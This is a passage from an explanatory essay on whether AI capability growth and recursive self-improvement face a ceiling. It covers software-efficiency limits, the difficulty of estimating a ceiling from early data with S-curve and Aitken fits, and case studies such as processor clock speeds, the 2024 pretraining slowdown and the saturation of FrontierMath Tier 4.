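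His third reason is bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a program's running time can be sped up and the rest cannot, making that part 10 times faster makes the whole program 5.3 times faster, and making it 100 times faster gives 9.2. Even if that part took no time at all, the program would be only 10 times faster. This limit holds until someone improves the slow part, and halving the time that part takes would raise the limit to 20. A bottleneck in research, such as having to wait for new chip factories, limits the pace of AI progress, but capability can still keep rising.

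Physical constraints, the fourth reason, would imply a ceiling if no new method or resource could get round them. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Shrinking them to the width of one atom would fit 100 times as many into a flat layer, fewer than seven doublings. Because people may find ways round particular constraints, he concludes only that growth will slow. Chalmers accepts that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, but he expects the foreseeable supply of energy to last for many generations of AI more intelligent than people.

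Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains. Part of this pattern comes from the choice of scale, since the Elo ratings used for chess and Go are logarithmic. If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of performance, there is no ceiling while the doublings continue.

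The last two reasons are much stronger together. The increase since 1972 is about 25 doublings. If chips can become at most three million times more efficient, they have fewer than 22 doublings left. If the energy used by hardware also stayed fixed and software did not improve, the remaining gains on Thorstad's measures would be smaller than those of the past half-century.

Even a proven ceiling would defeat Chalmers's argument only if it lay below superintelligence. He suggests that about a hundred increases in intelligence may be enough to reach that level. A hundred increases of 4.7% each multiply the starting level by about 100, and a hundred increases of 10% multiply it by almost 14,000.

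### How far software is from its limits

The published estimates for software measure how much less computing power it could take to train an AI system of a given capability. Forethought bases its estimate on the human brain, which performs about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning. Before GPT-6 existed, Forethought assumed that training GPT-6 would take about 10²⁹ operations. Treating the two kinds of operation as equally useful, it concluded that software could become at least 100,000 times more efficient. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that language models learn roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people.

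The brain is unlikely to be the limit. People spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, much of what they learn from is of poor quality, and the brain has biological constraints that computers don't. Forethought therefore adds a further factor of between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰, taken from work by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. This brings the total room for improvement to between 10⁹-fold and 10¹⁵-fold, with a midpoint of 10¹²-fold.

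The top of this range is a million times the bottom, and even this range probably understates the uncertainty. The factor for going beyond the brain rests largely on guesses collected in interviews. The comparison with the brain is also weak, because it includes only what a person learns in a lifetime. Evolution had already shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and an AI developer may have to use computing power to find a comparable starting point. Still, the estimate would have to be wrong by many orders of magnitude for software to be close to its limit.

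Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year, and perhaps tenfold or more. The table converts possible ceilings into years, assuming threefold and tenfold annual improvement.

| Ceiling on software efficiency, relative to today | Doublings left | Years at threefold a year | Years at tenfold a year |
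|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 1 million times | 19.9 | 12.6 | 6 |
| 1 trillion times | 39.9 | 25.2 | 12 |

The estimates in years assume steady progress up to the ceiling. Reaching it would take longer if progress slowed along the way, and less time if AI sped up the research. Epoch AI suspects that most past improvement came from better data rather than new algorithms. If so, a shortage of good data could stop progress well before algorithms reached their limit.

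Software efficiency is limited in every row of the table, but the practical consequences depend on how high the limit is. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 10,000 AI researchers. A tenfold ceiling would eventually let it run 100,000 on the same chips, while a million-fold ceiling would let it run 10 billion, more than the number of people alive. A higher ceiling would also delay the slowdown. If efficiency followed a logistic curve, a tenfold ceiling would already be reducing its growth rate by a tenth today, while a million-fold ceiling would not do so until efficiency had risen 100,000-fold.

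The difference is much smaller if ability rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of efficiency, as in Thorstad's examples. The million-fold ceiling then allows only six times as much further gain in ability as the tenfold one.

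## Estimating a ceiling from early data

Estimates of the ceiling that start from physics or the human brain span many orders of magnitude. Another approach is to fit a curve to the progress recorded so far and read off where it levels out. This can work once the slowdown is well under way. Before that, curves with very different ceilings fit the same record almost equally well.

### Why early data carry little information

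Take a logistic curve, which starts out almost exponential and levels off at a ceiling K. Compare it with an exponential that has the same starting level of 1 and the same growth constant. When the exponential reads E, the logistic curve reads

KE / (K − 1 + E).

| Exponential | Logistic, ceiling of 100 | Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 | Gap between the two logistic curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1% |
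| 10 | 9.17 | 9.91 | 8% |
| 30 | 23.3 | 29.2 | 25% |
| 100 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 81% |

When the exponential has grown tenfold, a measurement error of 10% can hide a tenfold difference in the ceiling. The gap between the curves becomes obvious only as the lower one approaches half its ceiling.

In the table, we also assume that we know the growth constant. If the curve with the higher ceiling grew just 3.4% more slowly, its value in the second row would also be 9.17. When we estimate both the ceiling and the growth constant from the same data, a lower growth constant can offset a higher ceiling.

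*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) attributes the difficulty of estimating a ceiling from early data to the structure of S-shaped curves in general. These curves combine a growth term with a damping term, and early data are informative only about growth. The paper constructs a family of curves that are exactly exponential up to half their ceiling and start to slow only then. For these curves, even infinitely many perfect measurements from the exponential phase would give no information about the ceiling. Fitting a logistic curve to the same measurements would still produce an estimate, but its apparent precision would come from assuming that the curve is logistic.

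### How large the errors are

*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994) reports the most encouraging result. It describes about 35,000 fits to simulated data, with varying amounts of noise and varying coverage of the curve. When the data covered at least half of the curve's range and each point was accurate to within 10%, the error in the estimated ceiling was below 20% at 90% confidence.

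That rule is hard to use because one already needs a good idea of the ceiling to know whether the data cover half of the range. The simulated data also followed a logistic curve, so the results don't account for the risk of choosing the wrong type of curve.

Estimates of the ceiling also tend to be too low. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) warns that every fitting program is biased towards low ceilings, and that noise makes the bias worse. To compensate, he usually makes several fits with different weights on the data and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, though he points out that this was within the expected error.

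Sandberg and colleagues find that ceilings estimated early tend to drift towards twice the current level, because the fit places the inflection point close to the present. They suggest treating these estimates as lower bounds unless there is reason to think damping sets in quickly and then changes little. Estimates can be even lower in studies of how products spread. Van Den Bulte and Lilien report in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models* that the fitted ceiling is often close to the number of adopters in the last period observed.

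Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate the final size of an outbreak. In *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026), Karami, Smirnova and colleagues simulated outbreaks from a modified logistic curve with a known final size of 20,000 cases. They fitted the curve to the first 20 time units of data, then the first 30, and so on up to 90, with 500 noisy versions of the data for each setting. The final size was the least certain of the three parameters they estimated. With the noisier data, its uncertainty could rise as growth began to slow, and it fell sharply only once the data extended past the peak in new cases. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) also finds an extremely wide confidence region for a logistic ceiling when the data stop around the middle of the curve.

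Real forecasts have done no better. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert correctly predicted that US oil production would peak around 1970, but he also expected a global peak between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues show that forecasters kept predicting an imminent global peak while production went on rising. They also cite a July 2020 forecast that COVID-19 would infect 14.12 million people in total. When they wrote a little over a year later, the count was at least ten times as high.

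Knowing how the process works helps more than a better method of fitting a curve. Forecasters of new products often use the Bass model, an S-shaped curve in which some people adopt a product on their own initiative and others imitate them. According to *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026), every method of estimating the Bass model is unreliable early on. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026), a Bass curve fitted to the early spread of home solar panels missed later quarterly figures by 47% on average, while a model of how households decide whether to buy missed them by 16%.

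Sandberg and colleagues tested a simpler kind of prior knowledge, the curve's growth rate. In each of 500 trials, they estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy points, the last taken when the curve was only 27% of the way to its true ceiling of 1. The estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. Both averages are close to 1 partly because they assumed in advance that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer. They note that the estimate from a single trial is far more uncertain than the average.

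### Extrapolating from three levels

The best first step is to plot the natural logarithm of each generation's gain twice, first against the generation number n and then against ln n. If the gains shrink by a fixed ratio q, the first plot is a straight line, and q is e raised to its slope. If the gains shrink as a power of the generation number, 1/nᵖ, the second plot is a straight line with slope −p.

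If the ratio looks fixed, three successive levels are enough to calculate a ceiling. Call the last level x, the gain that led to it b, and the gain before that a. The gain ratio is then b/a, and the geometric formula for all the remaining gains simplifies to b²/(a − b). This gives

ceiling = x + b²/(a − b).

The mathematician Alexander Aitken introduced this extrapolation method in 1926. Suppose an AI system and its first two successors have levels of 100, 110 and 118 on some scale. The gains are 10 and 8, so their ratio q is 0.8 and the ceiling is 118 + 64/2, or 150.

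Now suppose each level has an error of about 1. The table shows what happens if only the middle measurement changes.

| Middle level | Gains | Gain ratio | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 11, 7 | 0.64 | 130 |
| 110 | 10, 8 | 0.80 | 150 |
| 109.5 | 9.5, 8.5 | 0.89 | 190 |
| 109 | 9, 9 | 1 | none |

An error of less than 1% in one measurement can move the estimate from 150 to no ceiling at all. If all three levels have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, then about one time in five the measured gains will not shrink, even though the true ones do. The formula magnifies small errors about fifty times in this example, so estimating the ceiling to within about 10 points would require measuring each level to within about 0.2.

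Aitken's formula also gives a ceiling when there isn't one. The gains 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have no limit to their total, but the formula always estimates a ceiling slightly less than 1 above the current total. After ten gains, the total is 2.93 and the estimate is 3.83. After a thousand, the total is 7.49 and the estimate is 8.48. This is a reason to repeat the calculation as new levels arrive. If the estimated ceiling keeps rising along with the level, the gain ratio is probably not fixed.

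### Two curves through the same five gains

Suppose the system in the example improves three more times, so that its levels are 100, 110, 118, 124.5, 130 and 134.8. Each gain has an error of about 10%. The table shows straight-line fits to the logarithms of the gains in both plots.

| | Gain 1 | Gain 2 | Gain 3 | Gain 4 | Gain 5 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 10 | 8 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.8 | |
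| Fixed ratio, q = 0.83 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 158 |
| Power law, p = 0.46 | 10.4 | 7.6 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 5.0 | none |

Both curves are within 6% of every measured gain, well inside the error. But the fixed-ratio curve never exceeds 158, while the power-law curve passes 158 in the eleventh generation and grows without limit, because power-law gains have a finite total only if p is above 1.

The usual error bars would not show this disagreement. Assuming a fixed ratio gives a 95% interval for the ceiling of about 150 to 175, while assuming a power law gives an interval for p of about 0.3 to 0.6, well below 1. Each analysis looks fairly conclusive on its own, but almost all of the uncertainty is in the choice between them.

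The next table shows roughly how many generations beyond the first five are needed before the right type of curve fits better than the wrong one 95% of the time.

| Error in each gain | If the gains really follow the fixed ratio | If they really follow the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3 | 6 |
| 20% | 7 | 18 |

These figures assume that the percentage error in each gain stays the same, which is optimistic because gains get harder to measure as the process approaches its ceiling. Each gain is a small difference between two large numbers, so to know a gain of 5 to within 10%, we have to know levels of about 130 to within 0.3%. If the levels stay that accurate while the gains shrink to 2.7, as they would by the eighth generation with a fixed ratio, the error in each gain rises to nearly 20%.

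### A ceiling fitted to AI progress

A forecast from early 2026 shows these problems in real data. METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time, and had found that time horizons were growing exponentially. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models released between 2019 and November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, so by this fit growth had already begun to slow. METR's own S-shaped fit had put the inflection point far in the future.

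The new curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise this error, whereas METR fitted the logarithm of the time horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curve only on the data they used to fit it. They also call continued exponential growth plausible, and say they aim to show how fragile the existing forecasts are.

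Their paper is dated 9 February 2026. In January, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. On 20 February, as Blockchain News reported, METR estimated a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander ranks the forecast first in a list of predictions that a trend was about to flatten. Next are official solar power forecasts, which predicted year after year that growth would level off, and United Nations projections of falling birth rates.

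The jump is strong evidence against a slowdown that began in mid-2025, but weak evidence about whether a higher ceiling exists. The new measurement was also very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours, because METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the best models well. This imprecision makes a ceiling harder to detect, since the most recent models matter most for detecting one.

### Safer practice

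The simplest precaution is to fit several types of curve and report all that fit about equally well. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses METR's data with four types, which fit the past almost equally well. Three of them reach a time horizon of one month at average dates between November 2027 and September 2028, while the fourth, which has a ceiling, almost never reaches it. The reanalysis also includes a curve that becomes infinite on a definite date, but the data barely changed the estimate of that date from the one assumed beforehand. The same check is useful for ceilings, because an estimate that the data have not changed is still only an assumption.

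A close fit to past data is weak evidence that a curve is the right one. In 1998, the forecasting researchers Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam simulated data from known processes and found that measures of fit alone were not enough to identify which process had produced the data, a warning that Sandberg and colleagues quote. A better test is to fit the curves without the latest points and see how well they predict those points.

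Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies this test to four measures of AI capability. It fits eight types of curve to the early data, scores their predictions mainly on the following six months, then adds one more observation and repeats. It also checks whether leaving out a few observations would change which curve predicts best. Three of the four measures showed progress speeding up, though several accelerating curves did about equally well. None of the eight curves levels off, so the test could detect acceleration but not estimate a ceiling. Testing for a ceiling would require including both curves that level off and curves that don't.

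In the invented series, hiding the last two gains leaves 10, 8 and 6.5. The fixed-ratio curve predicts 5.2 and 4.2 for the hidden gains, and the power-law curve predicts 5.9 and 5.4. The actual gains were 5.5 and 4.8, so the first curve is too low and the second too high by similar amounts. This test doesn't settle the question either, and a third type of curve might do better than both. Any ceiling for the series is probably above 150, and there may be none.

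It also helps to repeat the estimate as data accumulate and plot each estimate against the date of the last observation used. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* does this for the final size of the 2015 and 2016 Zika outbreaks in Brazil. An estimated ceiling is much more credible if it stays stable as the level rises towards it than if it rises with each new observation.

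Finally, forecasters can predict the next gain in writing before anyone measures it. For the invented series, the fixed-ratio curve predicts a sixth gain of 3.9 and the power-law curve predicts 4.6. With errors of 10%, one result would often be inconclusive, but by the eighth gain the predictions diverge to 2.7 and 4.0. Recording them in advance prevents anyone from switching curves afterwards and claiming that the data fit all along.

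*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast its author made in January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and a month later the author already considered that too low. Others could check the forecast too, because it named a quantity, a number and a date.

If nothing is known about the process behind a trend, Alexander suggests assuming it will last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, that would give AI progress about another seven years, with a 22% chance of a change within two. This is a rough estimate of when the trend will change, not of how high the ceiling is. Sandberg and colleagues caution against applying the same reasoning to the level a trend has reached, because a process following an S-shaped curve spends most of its time near the bottom or the top.

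### What a curve fit assumes

Every method in this section assumes that the process that produced past gains will also produce future ones. *Prediction of the final size for COVID-19 epidemic using machine learning* applied a generalisation of Aitken's formula to Egypt's case counts up to 15 June 2020. It estimated that the epidemic would end around 8 September with about 166,760 cases in total. Later waves took the count well past that, and no one could have predicted their size from the first wave's data.

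Modis argues that the assumption is less restrictive than it sounds. When marketing managers objected that a competitor might launch a powerful new product, he asked how often that had happened during the period covered by the data. They always answered "many times", so the curve already allowed for such launches. By the same reasoning, a record of AI progress that includes several breakthroughs allows for more of them at a similar rate. Ge and colleagues make a less favourable assumption. In their more detailed model, progress levels off unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning (training models to work through a problem before answering), which kept progress going after earlier methods had slowed. They say that judging whether to expect one requires knowledge of the field, and they leave the question open.

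Even when the process stays the same, more accurate measurement may not be enough to estimate the ceiling. Drake (2005) argues in *Fundamental Limits to the Precision of Early Warning Systems for Epidemics* that for diseases that spread from person to person, it may be impossible to predict the number of cases precisely enough to be useful, however good the information is. In one study he cites, seasonal winds made the timing of meningitis epidemics highly predictable, but not their size.

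The assumption that successive gains follow a fixed ratio is especially doubtful for recursive self-improvement, because each generation can change who or what does the research. If people design the first five generations and an AI system designs the sixth, the first five gains might fit a fixed ratio perfectly and still be a poor guide to the sixth.

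## Telling a ceiling from a temporary slowdown

A curve fitted to past gains shows how they shrank but not why. In the invented series, gains fell from 10 to 4.8 over five generations. A ceiling could produce that pattern, but so could a test that has become too easy, a frozen budget, a method that no longer yields much, or improvements that nobody has put to use yet. These causes lead to very different forecasts, so it helps to look for the cause of a slowdown.

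### Five causes and how to recognise them

Scores sometimes level off because they are near the test's maximum. Giving the same systems a harder test is a way to check for this. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score rose only from 94.6% to 96.0%. On another test, Terminal-Bench Science, it rose from 22.4% to 64.6%. Anyone who had only the first test would have seen almost no progress. METR had a similar problem with time horizons. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so its researchers had to build longer ones.

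The way testers run a test can also hold scores down. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model on a test of unfamiliar interactive environments. The model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the testing software preserved its reasoning between requests, so the set-up would have caused a plateau at 63%.

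A second possible cause is that growth in an input has slowed or stopped. Plotting gains against the input instead of time will reveal this. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 10 points. A laboratory that doubles its computing power every year gains 10 points a year. If it starts doubling only every two years, its yearly gain falls to 5 points, but it still gains 10 points per doubling.

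*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post from early 2026 on the forum LessWrong, predicts a slowdown of this kind. Time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The post predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. If a method uses 1% of the computing budget, a developer can give it 50 times as much computing power by raising its share to 50%. After that, a larger share can at most double the amount, and further growth requires a larger budget.

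Progress may also slow because one method is exhausted while others could still produce gains. To find out, a developer can put the same resources into the old method and a different one, and compare the gains. If everyone in a field uses the same method, they can't make this comparison, so they can't tell a temporary slowdown from a ceiling.

A delay or bottleneck creates a queue of finished improvements, which a process near its ceiling doesn't have. Suppose a laboratory's researchers produce 10 points' worth of improvements a year, but its testers can approve only 5. After two years the system has gained 10 points and another 10 are waiting. If the laboratory then hires enough testers to clear the queue within a year, the system gains 20 points in that time, twice what the researchers produce in a year.

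The remaining possibility is a real ceiling, in which case a harder test, more input, a new method and a cleared queue all fail to bring the gains back. This diagnosis relies partly on ruling out the alternatives, so it is only as reliable as the attempts to test them. The answer can also depend on which quantity is measured, since a real ceiling on a narrow quantity may only mean that one method of improving a broader quantity is exhausted.

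### Processor clock speeds

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it takes per second. Intel sold a 100-megahertz Pentium in 1994, and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in November 2004, a 38-fold increase in about a decade. Intel had cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 that October, and its fastest desktop chip of 2024 reached 6.2 gigahertz, only in short bursts. Two more decades at the earlier pace would have led to more than 5,000 gigahertz.

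The obstacle was heat. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to its capacitance times the square of the voltage times the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltage together. If a transistor becomes 30% shorter and narrower, its capacitance falls by 30%. Engineers can then cut the voltage by 30% and raise the clock speed by 43%. Power per transistor falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43, or 0.49 of its old value, and so does the transistor's area. The chip therefore runs faster without giving off more heat per square millimetre.

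By the mid-2000s engineers could no longer cut the voltage at that rate, because transistors that switch at a lower voltage leak more current when they are off. Lowering the switching voltage by a tenth of a volt can increase the leak tenfold or more. With the voltage fixed, the same shrinking and rise in clock speed double the heat per square millimetre.

Total throughput kept growing, because transistors continued to shrink and designers used the extra ones to do more operations at once. The 3.8-gigahertz Pentium 4 had a theoretical peak of about 15 billion single-precision calculations per second. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 AI chip, can do about 67 trillion, or about 4,400 times as many, with a clock speed below 2 gigahertz. It uses about six times as much power, so the increase per watt is around 700-fold.

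The slowdown of 2004 was close to a real ceiling on clock speed, at least for silicon chips with ordinary cooling, but parallel hardware could still increase throughput. Parallel hardware helps only with work that can be split up. Training a neural network splits up very well, so it gained much more than a program in which every step needs the result of the step before.

### The pretraining slowdown of 2024

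In November 2024 several news organisations reported disappointing gains from larger runs of pretraining, the phase in which a language model learns the patterns of a vast amount of text. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*, a Bloomberg article republished by NDTV, reported that in September OpenAI had finished an initial round of training on a model known internally as Orion. According to anonymous sources, Orion did badly on coding questions it hadn't been trained on, and it was a smaller step up than GPT-4 had been from GPT-3.5. The article also reported that a new version of Google's Gemini fell short of internal expectations, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus beat the older version by less than expected for its size and cost.

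Other accounts were similar. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* cites a report that Orion was not consistently better than its predecessor at programming. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, again citing anonymous staff, reports that Orion had matched GPT-4 after only a quarter of its training.

The reports were mostly based on insiders' impressions of unreleased models, judged against what their companies had hoped for. A gain can disappoint because it is smaller than the last one or because expectations were too high, and they don't clearly separate the two.

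Three of the five causes fit what people said at the time. In *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, Hu and Tong (2024) report that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued, which suggests an exhausted method. They also report that developers had used up the easily accessible data, which suggests an input that had stopped growing. An influential 2022 analysis had found that every fourfold increase in computing power requires twice as much data, so a training run with 100 times the computing power needs about ten times as much text. Hu and Tong also describe three bottlenecks: power shortages, hardware failures and training runs that took months to show a result.

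Developers responded by putting more effort into another method. That September, OpenAI had released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. Such models can perform better by using more computing power when answering, even if the underlying pretrained model stays the same. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker is an unusually favourable case, but it shows why researchers thought there was a lot of room left for improvement.

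Progress then sped up. In its April 2026 comparison of trends, Epoch AI found that on three of its four measures, reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, based on coding tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no change. The three measures that showed faster progress mainly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and reward. The slowdown was clearly temporary for those skills, but there is less evidence for work that is harder to check.

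The rebound doesn't show whether pretraining itself was near a ceiling. Epoch AI points out that several changes came within a few months of each other, including more computing power for answering and more reinforcement learning, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. OpenAI also kept working on pretraining, which it lists among the research bets behind GPT-6 Astra.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

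When Epoch AI released its mathematics test FrontierMath in November 2024, the leading models solved less than 2% of its problems. Epoch AI later added a harder level, Tier 4, with 50 problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that the best score on Tier 4 was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the level saturated.

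Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives one score from in between, for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives another, for GPT-5.4 Pro.

| Model | Version of the test | Score | Problems solved for each one missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | original | about 5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-5 Pro | original | 13% | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 38% | 0.6 |
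| GPT-5.6 Sol | revised | 83.0% | 4.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | revised | 97.6% | 40 |

In percentage points, the last gain is a third as large as the one before it. But in the right-hand column, the last two steps, each about eightfold, are the largest in the table. The apparent slowdown comes from the maximum of 100%.

The test had a hidden ceiling as well. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that a June 2026 revision corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed another seven. If the flaws made the test reject correct solutions to all 19, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the original version. A model stuck at around 60% might have looked as if it had reached its own limit. Because of the revision, the scores in the top three rows also aren't strictly comparable with those below them.

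Testing whether ability had levelled off too requires problems that are still unsolved. In October 2026, OpenAI released preprints on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of them as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof working with internal Claude models.

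These results show that ability kept rising after the test was saturated, but they don't provide a scale for measuring it, because developers choose which successes to announce. Adamczewski and Bloom address this in *FrontierMath Erdős* by fixing the list in advance at 68 problems that were open in August 2026. They gave five AI systems $300 of computing per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the others scored zero. If scores on this test stall at 10%, the test's maximum score won't be the reason.

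### Why overlapping S-curves can look like steady growth

As gains from faster clock speeds slowed, gains from parallel chips sped up, and the same happened when AI development shifted from pretraining to reasoning. A series of such shifts can keep the overall trend close to a straight line.

Suppose three methods each follow a logistic curve with a ceiling of 30 points. The first is halfway to its ceiling at time 3, the second at time 6 and the third at time 9. The table gives each method's contribution, slightly rounded.

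| Time | First method | Second method | Third method | Total | Gain since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 16.5 | |
| 5 | 26.4 | 8.1 | 0.5 | 35.0 | 18.5 |
| 7 | 29.5 | 21.9 | 3.6 | 55.0 | 19.9 |
| 9 | 29.9 | 28.6 | 15.0 | 73.5 | 18.5 |
| 11 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 26.4 | 86.2 | 12.7 |
| 13 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 29.5 | 89.4 | 3.2 |

From time 3 to time 9, the total rises by 9 to 10 points per unit of time, even though the first method has almost reached its ceiling by time 6. Growth then drops sharply because there is no fourth method. A fourth method that reached half its ceiling at time 12 would have kept the total rising at about the same rate, with a gain of 19.4 points between times 9 and 11.

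At time 9, this fourth method would have contributed only 1.4 of the 75 points, which would be hard to notice in the total. The straight line up to that point is therefore very weak evidence about whether growth will continue. It is more useful to look at each method separately and check whether any new one is growing quickly.

If methods multiply each other's effects instead of adding to them, the total can grow exponentially for a while. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints. With three such curves on their time scale, the total at first grows about 20-fold per unit of time. Growth slows to about 7-fold after the first curve passes its midpoint and to less than 3-fold after the second, and the total levels off after the third.

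In their fit to METR's data, the curve for basic model ability passed its midpoint in November 2024, and the curve for reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. From about July 2026, their forecast fell below METR's exponential one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest assessment, showed little sign of a plateau when it was published on 20 November. These capabilities are also getting harder to measure, according to the rest of its title. The assessment is evidence against an early plateau but tells us little about a later one. Growth in the fitted model still depends on further breakthroughs, and past breakthroughs don't guarantee another.

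New methods may also run out sooner than old ones did. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) examines 36 years of computer science and finds that the number of active research ideas follows a logistic curve after each major advance. Each advance raised the curve's ceiling, but later cycles levelled off earlier and then declined more sharply. In research on large language models, the number of active ideas had already begun to bend downwards, though the study treats this finding as provisional. It also counts ideas rather than measuring capability, and one very productive idea could add more capability than many that fall out of use.

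Even an endless supply of new methods can have a bounded total, and the tests for successive generations also apply to successive S-curves. Some models build in a limit by fixing the number of curves. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, criticises single logistic curves for setting ceilings too low and replaces them with three overlapping waves. Their heights are 4, 3.5 and 2.5, so the total still can't exceed 10.

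### The record of past predictions

People have often announced ceilings too early. *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* (Sparks, 2024), written for Georgetown Law in late November 2024, said that the era of exponential AI growth might be ending. The Decoder had written that language models seemed to have hit a ceiling. Epoch AI once warned on its page of sample problems that some Tier 4 problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades, but AI solved the last of them 14 months after the launch. Most of these writers hedged, and the observations behind the first two claims were probably accurate. The mistake was to judge the whole field's prospects by the trouble with one method.

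People have also wrongly expected some trends to continue. Intel expected the Pentium 4 design to reach about 10 gigahertz. The speed record for crewed jet aircraft rose from 976 kilometres per hour in 1945 to 3,530 in 1976, and no one has officially beaten it since. After the release of ChatGPT, Hu and Tong recount, technology companies publicly maintained that more data and computing power would keep producing better models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more careful. In remarks that NDTV quotes, he called the scaling laws behind this belief "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing but wasn't certain.

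Counting such examples doesn't give reliable odds, because they are the memorable cases and nobody has a full list of forecasts to compare them with. The two kinds of error also come to light at different speeds. One new record can refute a false claim that progress has stopped, but people who wrongly predict continued progress can dismiss years of flat results as a temporary slowdown.

### Evidence that would favour a real ceiling

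If gains shrink while the inputs keep growing at their old rate, the slowdown can't be due to a frozen budget. On their own, the shrinking gains are fairly weak evidence for a ceiling, because the cause may be an exhausted method, and because gains can keep shrinking without their total having a limit, as gains of 1/n do. A laboratory can learn more by doubling its researchers or computing power for a while and seeing whether the gains recover than by waiting. If the gains barely increase, a ceiling becomes more likely, though a bottleneck elsewhere would have the same effect.

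Plenty of headroom in the measure is more a precondition for explaining a plateau than evidence of its cause. If the best system scores 40% on a test that experts have checked for errors, a plateau there deserves an explanation, but that explanation could still be any of the other four.

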